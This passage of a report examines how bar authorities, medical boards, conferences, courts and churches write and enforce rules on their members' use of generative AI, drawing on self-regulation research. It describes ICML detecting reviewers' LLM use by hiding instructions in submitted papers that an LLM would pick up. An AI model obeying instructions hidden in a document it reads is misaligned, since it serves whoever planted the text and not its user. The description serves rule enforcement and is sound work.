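# Internal AI-use rules of professional bodies as evidence of governance capacity

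## Professional bodies, their AI rules and governance capacity

A professional body is an organisation that sets standards for an occupation or institution and for the people who belong to it. Bar authorities do this for lawyers and medical boards for physicians. Here the term also covers courts, scholarly journals and churches, which set standards for the people who work in them or submit work to them. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many of these bodies have issued norms on how their own people may use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly generative AI, which produces text or images in answer to a prompt. These norms vary widely in how binding they are. How well each one works is evidence of which existing institutions could govern the use of AI.

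In March 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading venue for AI research, rejected 497 submitted papers, about 2% of the total, regardless of their scientific merit. The papers belonged to 398 researchers who were also reviewing other submissions and had agreed not to use a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) for their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that these reviewers used one anyway. The organisers detected this by hiding instructions in the papers that only an LLM would pick up.

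A month earlier, in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, Leo XIV (2026) had invited the city's priests to "resist the temptation to prepare homilies with artificial intelligence". He argued that a mind weakens without exercise and that AI can never share the faith, which is the purpose of a homily. He described no way to detect AI use and no consequence for it.

The pope's request is a declaration, meaning a statement of principle that lacks at least one of a defined duty, a way to find a breach, and a penalty. An enforceable rule binds identifiable people, someone can establish a breach of it, and someone has the power to impose a penalty. ICML's ban was enforceable on paper, because ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every submission of a reviewer who breaks the LLM policy. In March 2026 it became an enforced rule, meaning an enforceable rule under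 which someone has imposed penalties.

These labels rank rules by how binding they are, but a declaration can still change behaviour. Some priests in Rome have probably written their own homilies since February because the pope asked them to, though nobody can count them.

### Governance capacity, and why AI tests it

Governance capacity is a body's ability to make rules, learn whether people keep them, and change behaviour when they do not. Learning whether people keep a rule is harder than making one, and AI makes it harder still, because a competent user can leave few signs of the tool in the finished work. Members also want to use it. *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026*, a talk to health regulators (Sherman, 2026), cited a national survey that put AI use among physicians at 81 percent, more than double the 2023 rate. Restricting something most members already do tests a body's governance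 capacity much more than banning something they all dislike.

AI rules are also easier to compare than other rules for groups such as lawyers and journal authors, which usually reflect decades of separate history. With AI, very different bodies faced the same new technology within about three years. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members are the boards that license American physicians, adopted an AI policy in April 2024. The American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation, published an opinion on generative AI that July. Vatican City State issued guidelines that December, and the Colorado Supreme Court amended its rules for lawyers in January 2026.

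The bodies differ in money, size and legal power, and the technology changed while they were drafting their rules, so comparing them falls short of a controlled experiment. By August 2025 the California Supreme Court was asking for guidance on agentic AI, which carries out several steps of a task without a human prompt at each step. The chatbots of late 2022 did not do this, so a body that wrote its rules late was partly dealing with a different technology.

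### Who can penalise whom

Five kinds of body matter for the comparison, and they draw on quite different powers.

| Body | Whom it can bind | Where its power comes from | What it can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar authority | Lawyers who hold the state's licence | The courts' power over the practice of law | The licence to practise law |
| State medical board | Physicians who hold the state's licence, and often other health workers | A state statute | The licence to practise medicine |
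| Journal or conference | Authors and reviewers | Control over what it publishes | A publication, or a place as reviewer |
| Court | Lawyers and litigants who file documents; its own judges and staff | Authority over its own proceedings; its role as employer | Money, standing before the court, a staff job |
| Religious body | Clergy, employees and volunteers | Church law; its role as employer | A clerical office, a job, a volunteer's role |

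In every US state the courts have the power to admit and discipline lawyers, and they generally exercise it through an office or agency whose form varies by state. The American Bar Association's *Directory of Lawyer Disciplinary Agencies* (2023) lists a disciplinary counsel inside the state supreme court in Nebraska, a separate commission in Illinois, and the state bar itself in Alabama. For physicians, each state legislature has passed a medical practice act, which defines the practice of medicine and, according to the older *Overview of State Medical Boards* from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), delegates enforcement to a board. The boards investigate complaints and discipline offenders, and the FSMB reports that in many states they also license other workers, such as physician assistants and acupuncturists.

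Journals and conferences have no statutory power, but researchers obey them because they need to publish. Like ICML, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has used this leverage, announcing that it would reject papers whose authors had made extensive use of an LLM without disclosing it. An author can usually submit a rejected paper elsewhere and so loses mostly time and prestige, whereas a lawyer who loses a state licence cannot practise in that state.

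Courts have two kinds of AI rules. Filing rules apply to the lawyers and litigants who submit documents to a court, and the judge who receives a bad document can act on it directly. Federal courts in the United States also keep their own rolls of lawyers, and the American Bar Association's directory refers complaints about those lawyers to the clerk or chief judge of the particular court. Internal rules apply to a body's own members, staff or officers. The Vatican's AI guidelines, *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State, 2024), include an internal rule for judges. They may use AI only to organise and simplify their work and to search case law and scholarship, and must interpret the law, weigh the evidence and decide cases themselves. A court has much less leverage over its judges than over the lawyers who appear before it, because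 judges in many systems are deliberately hard to remove.

Religious bodies have authority both as churches and as employers. Under Catholic canon law, a bishop can legislate for his diocese and can remove a priest from a parish by following a set procedure. Gulf Pine Catholic's *Decree of Promulgation* (2025) records that the bishop of Biloxi, Mississippi, legislated an AI policy for clergy, lay employees and volunteers, effective 1 January 2026. The Pillar's *How are dioceses handling AI policies* (2026) reports that employees there need a supervisor's express authorisation to use AI, and that few US dioceses had published an AI policy.

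A body can have the power to monitor AI use without setting a penalty for breaking its rules. The Archdiocese of Los Angeles' *Artificial Intelligence and the Use of Generative AI* lets technical staff monitor what people type into AI tools and requires anyone who learns of a violation to report it. It bans retaliation against people who report, but sets no penalty for the violation itself. The Vatican guidelines have the same gap. They apply to the city state's offices, courts, staff and contractors, list forbidden uses, and set up a five-member commission to monitor AI and report every six months. Penalties, if any, were left to implementing laws due within twelve months, and Vatican City State (2024) called the text a "compass" for that legislation. Read alone, both documents are declarations, though they come close to being enforceable rules. A general staff rule on misconduct might well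 supply the missing penalty.

All of these powers apply to people, but a profession's work may now pass to software that holds no licence. In January 2026 Utah's state AI office let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, with physicians reviewing the renewals in the first phase. According to Sherman, Utah's medical licensing board then asked the state to suspend the arrangement, and the state declined. The board could have disciplined a physician for careless prescribing, but it had no power over the product beyond making that request.

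### Licensing authorities and voluntary associations

A licensing authority has legal power to grant, suspend or revoke the right to practise. People may join or leave a voluntary association without losing that right. The public often confuses the two, understandably, since voluntary associations tend to be national, well known and quick to publish on new technology.

The American Bar Association, the standard example of a professional body with AI guidance, publishes model rules of conduct that states can adopt. Its Formal Opinion 512, of 29 July 2024, applies those rules to generative AI. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* describes the opinion as "not binding on lawyers". A lawyer can ignore it, resign from the association and keep practising. Colorado Judicial Branch's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026), which the state's supreme court adopted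 on 8 January 2026 with immediate effect, binds Colorado lawyers whether or not they belong to the association. The court wrote that a lawyer who uses technology in legal services "may be subject to discipline for a resulting violation of these Rules".

A bar association's name does not reliably show whether it regulates lawyers. In July 2026 the New York State Bar Association (2026) published a notice that it is a voluntary group with no role in licensing or discipline, and directed complainants to committees of the Appellate Division, a state court. The similarly named Washington State Bar Association houses its state's disciplinary counsel. Levin (2020), in *The End of Mandatory State Bars*, counted mandatory bars in 31 states and the District of Columbia, often organized as state agencies or arms of the judiciary. In research posted by Washington Courts, a mandatory bar is one that every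 attorney must join, and an integrated bar combines regulatory work such as discipline with the education and lobbying of an ordinary association.

A body that disciplines lawyers can also publish advice that does not bind them, so the type of document matters as well as the institution. Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinions* states that the association's ethics opinions are advisory only and that the binding rules come from the Washington Supreme Court. In California, advice may become a rule. The State Bar had issued practical guidance on generative AI, and on 22 August 2025 the state's supreme court sent a letter directing it to consider adding the guidance to the Rules of Professional Conduct. State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the resulting changes to six rules. These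 were still proposals when a second round of public comment closed on 6 August 2026, almost a year after the court's letter.

The split is sharper in medicine. The FSMB supports its 69 member boards with credential checks, a database on physicians and the national licensing examination. "We don't license or discipline — our member boards do," Sherman told his audience, speaking for himself and not for the federation. A physician can lose a licence for breaching the FSMB's 2024 AI policy only if a state board holds the physician to the same standard. The boards have moved slowly. Sherman reported a review of public minutes from 63 boards, in which 24 had put AI on the agenda since 2023, and judged most boards to be at the stage of "awareness". There are few signs that the boards have gone on to adopt AI policies of their own.

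Voluntary associations still matter because licensing authorities use their guidance. Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) relies on the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 in stating that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

### Duties older than AI

The Alabama opinion also argues that AI "does not create new ethical duties for lawyers", because general duties that predate AI, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty to a court, already cover its use. The Colorado court took the same approach and listed ten existing rules that might apply to a lawyer's use of AI, from reasonable fees to the supervision of assistants. This complicates any count of AI rules, since a body that has written none may still be fully able to punish misuse of AI, and a long AI policy may add little to a body's powers.

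General duties are most clearly useful against fabricated citations, which are references, often produced by AI, to cases or papers that do not exist. The State Bar of California gave their continued appearance in court filings as a reason for its amendments. Anyone with access to a law library can establish that a case does not exist, but it is harder to show that a lawyer drafted an accurate brief with AI without disclosing it. This difference matters for two newer types of rule. Disclosure rules require people to say that they used AI, and verification rules require them to check AI output before relying on it.

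### Kinds of evidence

Research on self-regulation can help predict when a group will police its own members, but it cannot show whether a particular bar or journal does. The text of a rule shows who owes what to whom and whether there is a penalty, but not whether members comply. A strict rule may go unenforced for years.

Evidence of compliance has to come from other sources. Researchers can estimate how much AI-written prose appears across thousands of papers and compare that with authors' disclosures. These estimates can show that a rule is failing, but they are too weak at the individual level to identify anyone to penalise. ICML's field test did identify individuals, but only at one conference and with a trick that, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged, would catch only the more careless users.

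Sanction records prove that someone was punished, but the totals are hard to interpret because cases increase both when misuse spreads and when courts look harder for it. A body with no cases may have compliant members or may not be checking. Where outsiders cannot observe AI use, as in a judge's chambers, the evidence consists of surveys and discovered errors. Surveys depend on respondents being candid about AI use, which some of their employers restrict, and errors that nobody notices are missing from the evidence.

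## What research on self-regulation predicts

Research on how groups police their own members began decades before any bar or journal wrote an AI rule. Political scientists have asked what makes an agreement between states resemble law, and management researchers have measured whether industries that promise to regulate themselves pollute less. Most of this work concerns states, firms or farmers, so it applies imperfectly to individual lawyers, physicians and researchers. It still suggests features to look for in an AI rule and then check against the record of penalties.

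### Obligation, precision and delegation

Because international law has little central enforcement, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) proposed three scales in *The Concept of Legalization* for measuring how law-like an international arrangement is. Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct by legal rules and procedures. Precision is the degree to which a rule defines unambiguously what it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is the degree to which third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The scales can vary independently. Rating each as high or low gives eight combinations, from the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (high on all three) to the Group of Seven (low on all three).

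Suppose a bar authority adopted this invented clause: "A lawyer shall not enter information that identifies a client into a generative AI service without the client's written consent. The disciplinary tribunal shall decide complaints under this rule."

The rule scores high on obligation because it says "shall not", comes from a body with power to make rules, and admits only one narrow exception. On Abbott and colleagues' indicators, escape clauses lower the score, and a text that expressly denies any intent to bind scores lowest. The rule is fairly precise, but it leaves open whether a job title and a home town might identify a client, and whether a word processor with built-in AI might count as a generative AI service. Delegation is high as long as the tribunal's decisions are binding and clients can complain to it directly. Small changes in the wording change these scores considerably.

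| Version of the clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | High | Fairly high | High |
| "Should avoid entering, where practicable" replaces "shall not enter" | Low | Middling | High on paper |
| "Shall use AI responsibly" replaces the ban | High | Low | High |
| The second sentence goes, and nobody else hears complaints | High | Fairly high | Low |

Abbott and colleagues would rank the version with "responsibly" close to the original, even though it looks the weakest to a casual reader. Their comparison is the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, which bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and leaves courts to decide case by case what that covers. They treat a vague rule interpreted by a strong court as nearly equal to full legalization. Without such a court, the people a vague rule governs usually interpret it themselves. General duties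 such as competence and honesty are similarly vague, so the framework predicts that a disciplinary tribunal can make them effective, but that they will have little effect in the code of an association without one.

Abbott and colleagues also caution against equating precise rules with strict ones. In their example, a sign that reads "drive slowly" can slow drivers more than a 55-mile-an-hour limit, if they normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40. Nor do they claim that harder law is better, since a soft text may be all that the parties will accept at first. The 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer required very little of its parties, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added detailed duties. California's attempt to turn its bar's AI guidance into rules of conduct is a similar move from softer to harder rules.

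Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization so that researchers could ask whether legalization improves it. That omission is also the framework's main limit for judging AI rules. The invented clause scores well on all three scales, but breaches of it might still go undetected, because a lawyer who pastes a client's letter into a chatbot at home leaves no evidence that the client or the tribunal is likely to see.

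### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom put monitoring near the centre of her theory. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared groups that share a resource which each member is tempted to overuse, such as alpine pasture, irrigation water or an inshore fishery. Some had managed theirs for centuries, while others had failed. From the lasting cases she drew eight design principles:

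- The group and the resource have clear boundaries.
- The rules fit local conditions.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
- Monitors answer to the users, or are users themselves.
- Sanctions are graduated, meaning that they start small and grow with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.
- Members have cheap and quick ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise.
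- Large systems organise in nested layers.

In Ostrom's cases, monitoring usually took few resources because someone gained from doing it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined farmers for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine. Where farmers take turns using water, the next in line has good reason to check that the current one stops on time. Small first penalties were useful too. Ostrom argued that many people will keep a rule as long as they believe most others do. When someone gets a modest fine, they learn that somebody noticed, and everyone else sees that offenders get caught. A modest fine also doesn't drive out a member who broke the rule once in a bad year.

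Professions satisfy some of these principles easily. A bar association knows exactly who its members are, and the members usually have some say in the rules. Professions differ most from a village in monitoring, because members can't see each other's chatbot prompts the way villagers can see an extra cow on the pasture.

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, describes a pyramid of responses that a regulator can use with a firm. From bottom to top, these are persuasion, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and revocation of the licence. The pyramid is widest at the bottom because a regulator should use the lower steps most. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up only when the firm fails to cooperate, and moves back down when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the threat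 of the top steps makes persuasion work, since a firm that could lose its licence has a reason to listen to friendly advice.

Members may therefore ignore a body that can only persuade, since they face no penalty, and they will guess that a body that can only expel would hesitate to do so for an ordinary breach. Many voluntary associations have both problems because they can advise or expel members but have few sanctions in between. Licensing authorities generally have a wider range, from a reprimand up to revoking a licence.

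### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The American chemical industry tested the persuasive end of the ladder on a large scale. Its reputation fell in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. The programme's ten principles and six codes together contained more than 100 management practices.

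The codes prescribed activities but not results, and firms set their own targets for cutting waste. Each firm graded its own progress every year, its chief executive signed the report, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory revoke a membership but had expelled no member under the programme.

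King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. Federal law requires American manufacturers to report each plant's releases of toxic chemicals, which gave the researchers ten years of data (1987 to 1996) on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size and part of the industry in that year. The difference measures how dirty a plant is for its type, and a firm's score is the average difference across its plants, weighted by plant size.

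Large firms, well-known firms and firms concentrated in chemicals joined more often than others, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. Firms that polluted more than others of their type also joined more often. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant, at 0.045 points a year on the relative scale, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. For total emissions, the annual rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by less than 2 among members.

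King and Lenox found no sign that the programme sped up its members' progress. They advise caution about claiming that it made members worse, because the members' lag was no longer significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms. Their models explain only a small part of the year-to-year variation, because pollution tends to fall in jumps when a plant installs new equipment. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

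King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism. Firms could adopt the codes on paper and gain some protection from critics while spending little on carrying them out. They call this a "smoke screen", because a common code makes careful and careless firms look alike from outside. They also note that the chemical firms were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can defend by improving public perception without reducing pollution. Fishermen who share a fishing ground cannot solve their problem this way, because overfishing hurts them whatever the public thinks. Professional bodies are more like the chemical firms. A bar association that publishes AI principles gives the public some reassurance about the whole profession, including the members who never read them.

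The study covers one programme, which had no penalties, so it cannot show that penalties would have fixed it. King and Lenox compare the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear plant operators regulate themselves. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful. It twice sent its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The nuclear industry also had fewer firms and less competition, so the regulator's presence is only one possible explanation for the institute's success. King and Lenox therefore hypothesise that self-regulation needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who could be a state agency, an independent certifier or the press.

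The chemical industry later moved in this direction. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the findings, the industry said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they don't show whether these changes helped.

### Surveillance and explicit threats

Adding penalties may not be enough to make self-regulation work. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) followed a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when a commitment to self-regulate led to better compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

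Short and Toffel explain the weaker follow-through among directly threatened facilities by motivation. An organisation that commits itself freely may do so partly because it thinks the conduct is right, and a direct threat can undermine that motive. But the study was not an experiment, and regulators presumably threaten the facilities that worry them most, which might have followed through less in any case. Short and Toffel did find that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

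Every facility in the sample was subject to the Clean Air Act throughout, so even those that received no explicit threat could be punished for breaking the law. The result therefore doesn't show that penalties are unnecessary, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence. Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder predicts much the same pattern, with regulators taking a cooperative tone while keeping a severe penalty available. For a professional body, this probably means that frequent checking matters more than stern wording, and that a rule which relies on goodwill will work worst on members with a history of carelessness.

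Customers can do some of a state regulator's work by monitoring firms and threatening to take their orders elsewhere. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China certified to management standards published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The firms complied with the standards to different degrees, depending on their own capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and whether they expected customers to penalise a breach.

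### How AI programmes measure up

Soft-law programmes create substantial expectations that governments cannot directly enforce. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant report 634 such programmes for AI published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 onwards. About 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned a mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

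That share overstates how many programmes had penalties. *Soft law 2.0*, another account of the same survey, lists mechanisms that include staff training, internal committees, dedicated budgets and commitments by senior executives, as well as firmer ones such as third-party verification. A company that trained its staff in its AI principles would therefore count towards the 30%. But the survey recorded only publicly stated mechanisms, and some programmes may have had others. The survey also ends three years before ChatGPT, and only 23 of the programmes (3.6%) were professional guidelines or codes of conduct. It therefore shows more about the habits that professional bodies inherited than about their present rules.

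Soft law is still used for the most capable models. In June 2026 the US government set up a review in which companies may submit unreleased frontier models up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, calls the executive order that created the review a "textbook example of soft law". In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the order is fairly precise about timing but creates no obligation to take part.

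In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant defends soft law on practical grounds, adapting Churchill's remark about democracy to suggest that soft law may be the worst form of governance except for all the others. *Soft law 2.0* recommends repairing it by tying compliance to something people want, such as insurance, a grant or publication in a leading journal.

### Seven candidate features

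This research suggests seven features that might distinguish the rules professional bodies enforce from those they don't: a binding duty, a precisely defined act, a breach that leaves a visible trace, someone with a motive to look for breaches, control by the body over something the violator needs, an independent decision-maker, and enough money and staff to act. No work cited above proposes this list, and some of the researchers would dispute items on it.

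A feature is not necessary for enforcement if bodies regularly penalise people under rules that lack it, and it does not explain enforcement if it is just as common among rules that nobody enforces. Seven features, each present or absent, allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, far more than the number of bodies with a useful record. Some bodies, especially courts, may also have most of the features at once, which makes it hard to tell which one leads to enforcement. Clear counterexamples will therefore be more informative than a tally of features.

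The requirement of a *binding duty* comes from the obligation scale. Without such a duty, an accused member can reply that the text was only advice. Repeated penalties based on advisory guidance alone would count against this requirement. Penalties that cite guidance but rely on a general duty would not, because the general duty is binding.

A *precise act* is one that two informed people would agree had or had not happened. The rule applied to it can be vague. For example, a tribunal may apply a duty of competence that doesn't mention citations to a lawyer who cited a non-existent case, which is a very precise act. If bodies often penalised people for something as debatable as relying on AI too heavily, the precision of the act would look unimportant.

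The irrigators Ostrom studied could see a neighbour's open sluice, so a breach left a visible trace. With AI, the trace has to be in the finished work or in a record that someone keeps. This may be the feature that most AI rules lack. A good number of penalties for invisible breaches, such as typing confidential text into a chatbot, that came to light through confessions or tip-offs would suggest that enforcement doesn't depend on a visible trace. A body can also sometimes create a trace, as ICML did with its hidden instructions, so a rule may be enforceable even when breaches don't naturally leave one.

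A trace helps expose a breach only if someone looks for it. A false reference in a journal article can go unnoticed for years, while the opposing side in a lawsuit has good reason to look up every case in a brief. Törbel's fining official and the Chinese firms' customers both suggest that it matters whether someone has a motive to look, not only whether they can. This would be in doubt if most known breaches came to light through routine checks by people with nothing to gain, or if rules produced no more cases when someone had a motive to look for breaches than when nobody did.

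*Control of something the violator needs* separates a licensing authority from a voluntary association, and a leading journal from an obscure one. Many sociologists would object that shame can also make members comply. Responsible Care relied on shame, holding meetings in which laggards faced their peers, and had poor results, but one programme cannot settle the question. If bodies with nothing to withhold changed their members' use of AI by naming offenders or simply by asking, this feature would matter much less.

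The theories disagree most openly about whether self-regulation needs an *independent decision-maker*. Abbott and colleagues treat delegation to third parties as central to law, and King and Lenox want outsiders to enforce the rules because a trade association is poorly placed to punish its own members. Ostrom's lasting groups often had monitors from their own ranks. If members of a professional body regularly penalised one another, even to their own disadvantage, that would support Ostrom on this point. However, her groups were mostly small and their members depended on each other for a living, which is less true of a national profession.

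*Money and staff to act* is the least theoretical of the seven. Close surveillance of the kind Short and Toffel describe needs inspectors, and every step on Ayres and Braithwaite's ladder takes staff time. Budgets might matter less where outsiders, such as opposing lawyers, detect misuse at no cost to the body. A good test would be to compare bodies with similar powers but very different budgets. If they penalised the misuse of AI at similar rates, resources would no longer belong on the list.

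## What the rules say: lawyers and courts

The wording of a rule is enough to establish some of the seven features, mainly whether a duty is binding, how precisely the rule defines the act, and which penalties are available. American lawyers are a good group to study closely because their institutions have written about AI at every level of authority, from advice to binding rules. The same duty may be advice in one state and a condition of filing in another.

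### From advice to binding text

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, is detailed but not binding. In it, the association's ethics committee works out what its model rules on competence, confidentiality, communication, honesty to courts, supervision and fees each imply for generative AI. A lawyer who relies on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review" may breach the duty of competence. How much review is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate would not necessarily have to read every contract in the full set.

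The committee was stricter on confidentiality. Some tools learn from what users type, so information about one client could appear in an answer to somebody else. Lawyers need the client's informed consent before entering such information into one of these tools, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes prompting a tool to draft a pleading can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent checking the draft, but not for the hours the drafting would once have taken.

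States that have addressed lawyers' use of AI have mostly issued ethics opinions like Alabama's, which apply general duties to the new tools. According to LawNext (2026), a blog by the lawyer and journalist Bob Ambrogi, these opinions have persuasive but not always disciplinary force. Voluntary associations have continued to produce longer documents. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, is 96 pages long and has a separate guideline on AI tools that record, transcribe and summarise conversations.

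Unlike these associations, the State Bar of California disciplines lawyers, and its advice sounds more like a set of orders. In May 2026 its board approved an updated Practical Guidance on generative AI, which replaced a version from November 2023. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) explained the changes to the board in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*. The guidance uses "must" throughout, but each use rests on a binding rule or statute cited beside it. A lawyer who did something the guidance forbids would face discipline only if the conduct also broke one of those rules or statutes.

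The update made one duty less precise. The 2023 version required lawyers to anonymise client information before entering it into an AI tool. The 2026 version bars them from entering confidential information into a tool that "may present material risks to confidentiality or security" unless the client gives informed consent. The older duty was easier to check, since anyone reading a prompt can see whether it names the client. The newer one suits the secure tools that law firms can now buy, but informed lawyers could easily disagree about whether a particular tool presents a material risk.

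The guidance is firmer on agentic AI. Its examples include systems that prepare answers to the other side's requests for evidence and systems that handle the intake of new clients. Lawyers must not let such a system file documents or communicate with a court on its own, and must review and approve anything that goes to a court. They must also limit what the system can reach, because an agent with standing access to a firm's email and files can leak one client's information into another's matter. In general, a lawyer's duty of oversight grows with the system's autonomy. A footnote places this duty under competence rather than under the rule on supervising assistants, which concerns nonlawyers who work for the firm.

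Colorado's amendments have more formal authority because the state's supreme court adopted them. Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), co-written by a justice of that court, traces them to 2023, when fabricated citations first drew wide attention and the court asked its standing committee on the conduct rules to respond. A subcommittee reviewed the rules one by one. It wanted wording that would not need amending again for each new technology, which helps explain why the amendments are so general.

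The court approved three changes on 8 January 2026. A new paragraph in the introductory Scope section provides that technology, including AI, "does not diminish a lawyer's responsibilities under these Rules". A revised comment on the competence rule tells lawyers to keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technologies". A new comment lists the ten rules that may apply to AI use. The authors call the amendments "modest and neutral".

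They also describe Colorado as the first American jurisdiction to write AI into its ethics rules, which seems wrong. The Supreme Court of Florida added a warning about generative AI to the comments on four of its conduct rules in 2024, according to *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), a local court order from Florida's Fifteenth Judicial Circuit.

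Both states changed comments, the explanatory notes printed under each rule. Colorado follows the American Bar Association's model, under which comments guide interpretation and "do not add obligations". A Colorado lawyer whose AI tool invents a case can lose their licence under the older rules on competence or honesty to a court. The January amendments therefore score high on authority but barely change the list of punishable acts.

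### California's six proposed amendments

California's proposals began with a one-page letter of 22 August 2025 to the State Bar from the clerk of the state's supreme court, writing on the court's behalf. The court wanted lawyers across the state to know about the 2023 guidance. It directed the State Bar to consider using the comments on the Rules of Professional Conduct, rather than new rules, to set out the guidance's principles and cover newer developments, including agentic tools.

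The State Bar of California's ethics committee approved a first version in March 2026 and revised it in June after public comment. LawNext quotes the first version at length, and the State Bar has summarised the second.

| Rule | First version (March 2026) | Revised version (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Competence | Lawyers "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" | Lawyers must exercise professional judgment about every aspect of use, including inputs; an express duty to verify applies to cited authorities |
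| 1.4 Communication | Lawyers must inform the client when technology poses a significant risk or materially affects the representation | Lawyers must keep evaluating what they need to tell the client, given the risks, the benefits and the client's sophistication |
| 1.6 Confidentiality | To "reveal" a secret includes exposing it to an AI tool where this creates a "material risk" of improper access, retention or use | The threshold becomes a "substantial risk", and lawyers should consider data retention, model training and security |
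| 3.3 Honesty to courts | Lawyers must verify that cited authorities exist and are not fabricated, misstated or taken out of context | Unchanged |
| 5.1 Managers | Managers must make reasonable efforts to set internal AI policies | Unchanged |
| 5.3 Nonlawyer staff | Lawyers must instruct and supervise staff on technology, including AI | Unchanged |

The revisions loosened the duties that are hardest to check but did not change the one on fabricated citations. A duty to verify "any output" would have covered every summary and draft email, and few lawyers who use AI all day could have complied. It would also have been nearly unenforceable, because nobody outside the firm sees most of that output.

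The first version proposed changes to the comments on California's rules. Under rule 1.0, comments "are not a basis for imposing discipline" and serve only to interpret the rules, so Ambrogi overstated the proposal's effect in writing that, unlike the guidance, it would put AI-specific duties into the enforceable rules. Mohebbi and Brewer told the board that the changes were to the comments because reminders and guidance should be enough until generative AI raises problems that the existing rules do not adequately address.

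A comment can still change the outcome of a case by settling what a rule means. For example, it is open to argument today whether a lawyer who pastes a client's letter into a public chatbot that retains it "reveals" the letter, since no person may ever read it. Under the revised comment, pasting the letter would count as revealing it whenever doing so created a substantial risk of misuse, and a disciplinary judge could apply rule 1.6 with much less hesitation.

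The proposals do not mention agentic AI by name, although the court had raised it. Ambrogi argues, probably correctly, that the duties to verify and supervise would cover an agent that researches and drafts a brief with little oversight. But the specific prohibitions, such as the one on autonomous filing, appear only in the Practical Guidance, which is the weakest of the instruments.

The second round of public comment closed in August 2026. The committee still had to take the amendments to the State Bar's board after that, and only the state's supreme court can adopt them. The process has already taken longer than the gap between some generations of the agentic tools that prompted part of it.

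### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Many lawyers think these amendments are pointless. *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (Black, 2026) argues that lawyers already have to read what they sign and make sure it is accurate. Briefs contained wrong citations and misquoted cases long before ChatGPT, though courts used to treat them as slips. Black therefore sees fabricated citations as a failure of competence rather than a technological problem, and thinks courts should keep educating lawyers and penalising careless ones under existing rules.

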